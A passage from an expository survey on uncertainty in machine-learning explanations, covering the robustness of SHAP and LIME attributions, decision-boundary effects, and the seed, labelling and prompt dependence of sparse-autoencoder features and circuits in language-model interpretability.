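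Schiller and colleagues interpret the negative scores as features moving down the ranking, but a fall lowers the score more than an equal rise increases it. A feature that falls from second to fourth scores −1, while one that rises from fourth to second scores only 0.5. Randomly reshuffling 11 features would give an average of about −0.65, so SHAP was close to chance and only LIME was clearly worse. On handwritten digits, all methods scored between −0.14 and −0.44, but randomly reshuffling the 784 pixels would give an average of about −2.6, so these negative scores don't show that conveyance failed.

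A second measure of conveyance compares the simulated variances with those from the linear propagation formula. On the wine data, its correlation with the rank test was between −0.11 and 0.09 for every method. The researchers conclude that the two measures capture different aspects of conveyance, but a user would not know which to rely on.

An explanation method that conveys uncertainty also isn't necessarily robust. On the wine data, SHAP's uncertainty attributions had the best average score for robustness to input changes but barely reflected the added uncertainty, though a few extreme cases dominate those averages. An uncertain feature can still be important. Schiller and colleagues give the example of an unusually large house, whose size may be both the main reason for its predicted price and the main reason for doubting it.

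### The shape of the decision boundary

Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, trace fragile explanations to the shape of the decision boundary, the line or surface where a classifier switches between classes. In their example, two patients with similar cholesterol levels and sodium intake get the same diagnosis. If the boundary near them is jagged, the gradient may point to cholesterol as the main feature for one patient and sodium for the other. If the boundary is smooth, the main feature is the same for both.

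The GPEC method samples points on the boundary and measures the distance between them along it. This equals the straight-line distance if the boundary is straight, and bends make it longer. By default, the similarity of two boundary points is exp(−distance). The similarity k of two inputs is the average of this value over pairs of boundary points, with more weight on points near the inputs. In the limit where only the boundary point nearest each input counts, two inputs on the boundary have k = exp(−distance).

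It then uses a Gaussian process, which predicts an unknown function from known values at similar inputs and attaches a variance to each prediction. In the limiting case, with one known explanation, the variance for the other input is

1 − k² / (1 + σ²),

where σ² is the variance from the explainer's own sampling. If two inputs are 1 apart on a straight boundary and σ² is zero, k is 0.37 and the variance is 0.86. If the path along a jagged boundary is 3 units long, k is 0.05 and the variance is 0.998, so one explanation reveals almost nothing about the other. Sampling noise of σ² = 0.5 raises the variance for the straight boundary to 0.91.

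Hill and colleagues checked whether GPEC's uncertainty estimate falls when they force a model to be simpler. On the German Credit data, it fell from 2.67 to 0.25 as they increased the penalty on the number of leaves in boosted trees. A penalty on large weights reduced it from 0.236 to 0.078 on MNIST, but only from 0.029 to 0.028 on the CIFAR10 photographs. BayesSHAP's uncertainty stayed almost constant on the tabular data, as expected of a measure of sampling error. The test shows that GPEC responds to the model's complexity, but not that explanations with high GPEC uncertainty change more when the input changes.

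### A common cause and confident mistakes

Being close to a decision boundary could make a prediction uncertain and its explanation fragile without either causing the other. Suppose the bank predicts the probability of repayment from income alone, as P = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s rises steadily with income. With one feature, the SHAP value is P minus the average prediction, so a small change in s changes the SHAP value by P(1 − P) times that amount. This factor is 0.25 at P = 0.5 and 0.0099 at P = 0.99. Aleatoric uncertainty is also highest at P = 0.5, so in this example applicants with more uncertain predictions always have less robust SHAP values.

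The correlation would be perfect even if the bank knew the model exactly and so had no epistemic uncertainty. It would disappear if SHAP explained s instead of P, because every applicant's SHAP value would then change at the same rate.

The epistemic uncertainty in the experiments of Mikriukov and colleagues may largely measure the same closeness. If each tree in a forest votes 0 or 1, and a share p votes for the predicted class, the variance of the votes is p(1 − p). This variance depends only on how close the vote is, not on whether the trees disagree because data are scarce or because the classes overlap. Their trees were up to 15 levels deep, and trees that deep tend to produce votes near 0 or 1. For the boosted trees, built with LightGBM, the uncertainty came from a separate forest. The forest's uncertainty can't affect LightGBM's explanations, so any link between them must come from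 something they share, such as a region where the classes mix.

Other evidence supports closeness to the decision boundary as a cause of fragile explanations. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) runs LIME on an artificial function in which one class lies between two regions of the other. Doubling the width of LIME's neighbourhood barely changed the attributions well inside a class but changed them significantly near a boundary. Madaan and colleagues found that in 94% of cases, LIME's explanation of an input was less uncertain than its explanation of the nearest boundary point. But they had also linked stable explanations to inputs with one clearly nearest stretch of boundary, and such inputs can still be very close to it, so closeness alone may not make an explanation fragile.

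Confident predictions can have unstable explanations. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* reran the explainer on a fixed model and compared how much the feature rankings varied. Rankings generally varied more for uncertain predictions (probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6) than for confident ones (above 0.9 or below 0.1). But for some confident predictions they varied as much as a random baseline, and on the GMSC data they varied more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones with several kinds of model. A likely reason is that the attributions for these confident predictions were small and close together, so slight fluctuations were enough to reorder them.

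A confident prediction can also be wrong and have a perfectly robust explanation. Suppose grades stop rising at an income of 60 thousand, but the bank fits a straight line to a million borrowers who nearly all earn less. Every refit produces almost the same line, so the refitted models' predictions barely differ, even for an applicant who earns 100 thousand and whose predicted grade is 20 points too high. The gradient map is (0.5, −1) for every input. An uncertainty gate would therefore accept this explanation.

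Some of the measured fragility may come from changes in the model's output rather than from the explainer. Near a boundary, noise often changes the output, and Kiourti and colleagues argue that a robustness test should exclude such changes. Mikriukov and colleagues explained only the predicted class. If noise changed a bean's predicted class from one of the seven varieties to another, the two explanations may have concerned different classes, and a low τ would be expected.

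To separate the causes, researchers could compare cases with the same predicted probability but different amounts of nearby training data, using only disturbances that leave the output about the same. If the cases with less data still had less robust explanations, epistemic uncertainty would help explain robustness beyond closeness to the decision boundary. If not, a user could decide which explanations to rely on from the predicted probability, which every classifier in these experiments already provides without extra computation.

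## Uncertainty in explanations of language models' internal workings

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the computations a neural network performs between its input and its output. It takes more steps than attribution, and several of them rely on a second model that can also be wrong.

Suppose researchers want to know why a language model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". They conclude that a feature for plural nouns responds to "keys" and makes "are" more likely.

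| Step | What the researchers do | Main source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Choose prompts | Write sentences with singular and plural subjects | Other sentences might give another result |
| Record activations | Run the model and save the numbers its units produce | The choice of layer and word position |
| Train a sparse autoencoder | Split the activations into features | Random starting weights, training text, number of features |
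| Label the features | Ask another language model what the texts that activate a feature have in common | The texts it sees and the model that reads them |
| Find the circuit | Search for the parts of the model that produce "are" | The sample of prompts, approximations and settings |
| State a conclusion | "The model uses a plural-noun feature to choose the verb" | Other explanations may fit the same evidence |

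### Features that depend on the seed

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations h of one layer as a combination of many more features, of which only a few are active at a time. It rebuilds the activations as

ĥ = Wz + b,

where z holds the strengths of the features and each column of W is the direction of one feature. Training makes ĥ close to h while keeping z mostly zero. Many sets of features can do this about equally well, and nothing in the training objective favors the set the model itself uses, if there is one.

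In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with its best match in the other, and counted it as shared if the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders with about 33,000 features for one layer of Pythia 160M shared 42% of them. Two with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

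Some unshared features had convincing labels. For example, one run found a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other run had nothing similar. A clear label therefore does not guarantee that another run would find the feature. Older autoencoder designs, which penalise the total strength of the features, agreed more across seeds than newer ones, which keep a fixed number of features active.

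Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found more agreement. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though many reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. These results are compatible with the lower figures because the researchers studied a different model, used half as many features as the Pythia experiment, and compared only the columns of W.

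They also measured how much the unstable features matter by removing four of them for every stable one, since unstable features are active less often. Removing the unstable features still barely affected the reconstruction or the model's next-word prediction, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. Counting unstable features therefore overstates how much of the model's computation depends on the seed.

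### Labels that are true but not enough

To label a feature automatically, one language model reads texts that activate the feature and writes a short description. Another model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active, and the accuracy of its predictions is the label's score. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites earlier advice to treat these labels only as hypotheses.

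The scores depend heavily on which example texts the labelling model happens to see. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measures their reliability as the share of variance that comes from stable differences between features:

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features).

For one common score on Pythia-160M, reliability was 0.75 when only the labelling model changed, but 0.18 when the random draw of texts changed. With three of the four scores tested, the ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance. The average score hardly changed, so it did not reveal this instability. Low reliability can also mean that the features differ little in quality. Even then, a researcher who studies only the ten top-scoring features has chosen them largely by luck.

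A low score doesn't show whether the label or the feature is at fault. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, asked three experts to separate the two for 16,384 features of the model Gemma 2 9B. The experts judged 45% to 51% of the features to be well explained. Another 43% to 46% were active on texts with no recognisable common pattern, and a better labelling model would not help with those. Simple cut-offs on the scores, used in place of the experts, identified only 10% of such features and accepted 58% as well explained.

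These percentages are rough. Each expert gave a final category to only about 100 features, and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest. The researchers checked both sets of judgments against categories that one of them had assigned with help from a language model. The experts' judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. The check included many ambiguous features, so the classifier may do better on ordinary ones.

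An accurate label may still not identify a single feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that people had labelled and found only 235 different labels. About 82% of the features shared their label with at least one other, and "plural nouns" described 101 features across two language models. On average, knowing a feature's label left as much uncertainty about which feature it was as a choice among seven equally likely features. The most common labels in this collection mostly concern singular and plural words, so duplicates may be rarer elsewhere. But for the researchers studying "keys" and "are", "a plural-noun feature" could refer to dozens of different features.

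Labels also omit the range of inputs on which they hold. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, selected features of Gemma 3 27B that had labels about meaning and were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation. Depending on the layer, 7% to 15% of these features were inactive when the English sentence was reworded, and 21% to 30% were inactive on the Serbian translation. At the deepest layer tested, 26% were inactive on Serbian in Latin letters and 35% on the same words in Cyrillic.

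Karne chose features that worked in English and Russian, which exaggerates the difference between languages in the comparison with Serbian but doesn't affect the comparison between the two alphabets. Karne also looked only at the last token (a word or part of a word) of each sentence, so a feature active only on earlier tokens would count as missing. Labels from two language models gave almost the same results, so agreement between labellers would not have exposed the problem.

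Finally, a label usually describes what activates a feature, but the conclusion about "are" concerns how the feature affects the output. *From Input to Output* (2026) finds that the two can differ. Descriptions of what activates a feature were most reliable at the model's first layer, but the initial descriptions of features' effects on the output scored 0.23 there, compared with 0.47 at layer 24.

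### Circuits that depend on the prompts

A circuit is a small part of a network that is supposed to produce one behaviour. To find it, researchers measure how much each connection between components matters. They run the model on "The keys to the cabinet", but give one connection the value it would have had for "The key to the cabinet". The importance of connection e is

S(e) = Y(with e changed) − Y(with nothing changed),

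where Y might be the score for "are" minus the score for "is". If the change reduces Y from 3 to 1, then S is −2. The researchers average S over many prompts and keep the connections that matter most.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that a discovered circuit is an estimate and should come with a measure of uncertainty. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact importance across prompts was typically about half the mean. With a fast approximation of the kind needed for larger models, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

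Averaging reduces this variation. But the selection step keeps or drops each connection by comparing its average to a cut-off, so a small error in an average near the cut-off can change the circuit.

To see how much circuits change, the researchers drew 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts for each task and searched for the circuit again each time. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three tasks, including verb agreement. The average overlap between two circuits (connections in both divided by connections in either) was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72% of their connections.

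New datasets from the same sources gave an average overlap of 0.790, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799. The bootstrap figure of 0.561 may overstate how much a fresh sample would change a circuit, because a bootstrap resample leaves out some prompts and repeats others. The averages are also not fully comparable, because the paraphrasing test left out verb agreement.

The choice of method mattered even more in some cases. In one task, the model must complete a range of years with a later year. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, one method found a circuit of 28 connections and another found one of 10, with only three connections in common. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of inputs. This resembles the Rashomon set, except that the many alternatives that fit about equally well are circuits instead of models.

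Some of the instability may come from circuits that never captured the behaviour well. Across the bootstrap experiments, the circuits disagreed with the full model on an average of 44% of inputs. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8. They tested one family of search methods, but they expect a similar problem in any method that averages over a sample and then selects connections.

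### What replacement models leave out

Circuits can also be made of features instead of the network's original parts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) builds such circuits by replacing the model's feed-forward layers with a transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it uses its features to predict what a layer will do instead of rebuilding the layer's activations. The resulting attribution graph shows how features influence one another and the next word.

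The transcoder's predictions are imperfect, so the researchers add the prediction error back as an error node. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that this makes the replacement behave exactly like the original model, but only on the prompt under study. This match is guaranteed even if the features explain very little, because, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoder misses.

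*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes two scores for how much of the influence is explained. The completeness score is the average share of a node's incoming influence that does not come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of all influence on the output that traces back to the input words without passing through an error node. If 80% of the influence at each of three steps comes from features or words, completeness is 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.8³ = 0.51, because it counts only influence that avoids error nodes at all three steps.

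The gap between the replacement score and completeness can reveal a problem that completeness alone would not show. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) changed one fact stored in a language model but kept the old transcoder. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06.

A better score doesn't always mean better features. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, one transcoder had the second-highest replacement score despite the worst reconstruction, because it used 452 active features per token while others used 360. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore also checks whether the replacement predicts the same words as the original when it runs on its own. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time, but two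 models can choose the same token for different reasons.

The unexplained part can be essential. The survey describes circuits of autoencoder features that kept only about 0.21 of the model's performance when average values replaced everything outside them. Removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model. Attribution graphs also treat the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on earlier words, as fixed. Neither score measures this omission. For example, a graph could show that information from "keys" reaches the end of the sentence without explaining why the model drew on "keys" instead of "cabinet".

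### Comparing findings with randomised networks

Researchers can check whether their analysis would have produced similar results on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for this comparison. Its title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found apparent responses because it tested many parts of the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

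The proposed test extends the weight-randomisation check for saliency maps. The researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, then calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 random networks scores as well as the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper tests this with probes, which are simple models that predict some property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised copies. Randomised layers still carry information about which words are in the text, and a probe can use that information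 whether or not the network has learned to.

The third experiment predicted the coordinates of places from their names. Pythia-160M's word representations explained about 45% of the variation before any further layers processed them, and about 38% after passing through randomised layers. The final trained layers did clearly better than the randomised ones, so the finding still held, but the improvement was much smaller than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

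If a method fails the comparison with a random network, we can't attribute the information it finds to training, though the trained network may still contain that information. Other explanations may also fit even when one passes. The result also depends on which layers are randomised. The place-name experiment kept the trained word representations and randomised only the later layers, so it tested what those layers add.

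An autoencoder trained on a randomised network might well have a feature that responds to plural nouns, because "keys" and "key" are different words. But there is no reason to expect the randomised network to prefer "are" after "keys". Finding a plural-noun feature is therefore weak evidence that a language model uses it to choose the verb, and showing that the feature affects the verb is much better evidence.

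### Confirming a finding by intervention

Defenders of these methods can reply that a feature dictionary can be useful without being unique. If changing a feature changes the model's behaviour as predicted, the finding is true of the model, even if another autoencoder would have divided the activations into different features.

Suppose a layer has two activations with values 3 and 4, and the output is twice the first plus the second, or 10. Dictionary A has one feature for each activation, and these contribute 6 and 4 to the output. Dictionary B has features in the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Its first feature has a strength of 5 and contributes all 10, and its second is inactive. Two features produce the output in A, but only one does in B. Still, removing A's first feature does lower the output by 6, and removing all the active features in either dictionary lowers it by 10.

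Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that real autoencoders differ partly in this way. The unstable features in different runs pointed in different directions but together covered a similar region of the space of activations. That region had an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions, so two runs would overlap considerably by chance. However, a classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one run did nearly as well on another, which suggests that the similarity is not due to chance alone.

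The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* builds attribution graphs and lets researchers set features to chosen values and see the effect on the output. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a study by Hanna and Ameisen that included causal effect in its definition of planning. A feature counted as a plan for a rhyme only if it represented the word before the model wrote it and affected which word the model wrote.

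Interventions can mislead when a model has more than one way to produce the same behaviour. Suppose routes A and B are each enough to produce "are". Keeping only A preserves the behaviour, and so does keeping only B, so two incompatible circuits both pass the test. Removing only A from the full model changes nothing, which contradicts the claim that A alone is responsible, and the same is true of B. Removing both makes the behaviour disappear. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and recommends richer sets of interventions as the main remedy. It also cites work in which an intervention activated a route the model would not normally have used.

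An intervention also doesn't establish that a feature's label is correct. If strengthening a feature labeled "plural" makes "are" more likely, the feature affects the verb, but it might respond to "keys" for some reason other than the word being plural. Testing the label requires new inputs, such as irregular plurals or sentences in other languages.

### The chance that the whole chain is right

Errors at separate steps can compound. Suppose that the autoencoder, the labels, the circuit and the final interpretation are each right 90% of the time, and that the conclusion is right only if all four are. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.9⁴ = 0.656, or about 66%. The 90% figure is hypothetical. The measured overlaps between circuits can't replace it, because two circuits can differ without both being wrong.

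Errors shared between steps change the chance that all four steps are right. Suppose a poor choice of prompts makes all four steps wrong 5% of the time, and the remaining errors are independent. For each step to be right 90% of the time overall, it must be right 94.7% of the time when the prompts are good. The chance that all four are right is then 0.95 × 0.947⁴, or about 77%, compared with 66% if all errors were independent, because the errors tend to occur together. But shared errors are also harder to notice, since the steps can all seem to support the same wrong conclusion.

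A final intervention test can help more. Suppose a right conclusion passes the test 95% of the time and a wrong one passes 20% of the time. Starting from 65.6%, the chance that a conclusion that passes is right is

0.656 × 0.95 / (0.656 × 0.95 + 0.344 × 0.20) = 0.90.

If the conclusion fails the test, the chance that it is right falls to about 11%. But if the test uses the same unrepresentative prompts as the rest of the study, wrong conclusions might pass 80% of the time, and passing would raise the chance that the conclusion is right only from 66% to 69%.

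| Assumption | Chance that the conclusion is right |
|---|---|
| Errors never occur together | 60% |
| Errors are independent | 66% |
| Poor prompts cause some shared errors | 77% |
| Errors always occur together | 90% |
| Independent errors, and the conclusion passes a demanding test | 90% |
| Independent errors, and the conclusion passes a test with the same weakness | 69% |

The reply about non-unique dictionaries is also a reason to doubt that every step has to be right. If the conclusion would hold with any reasonable dictionary, only three steps matter, and the chance that all three are right is 0.9³, or about 73%, before any test.

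A non-exhaustive search found no study that propagates uncertainty through the whole chain, from prompts to conclusion. The measurements so far cover one step or a few neighbouring ones. Méloux and colleagues studied circuit discovery without autoencoders or labels, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* studied labels without circuits.

A nested experiment could measure how much each step of a circuit analysis adds to the uncertainty in its conclusion. Researchers might train five autoencoders, label each one three times, and search for the circuit on ten samples of prompts for each labelling, which would give 150 versions of the conclusion. If they measured the effect of the supposed plural-noun feature on "are" in each version, they could use the law of total variance to estimate how much of the variation came from training, labelling and prompt sampling. The experiment would not reveal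 a bias common to all 150 versions, such as one from using only short English sentences.
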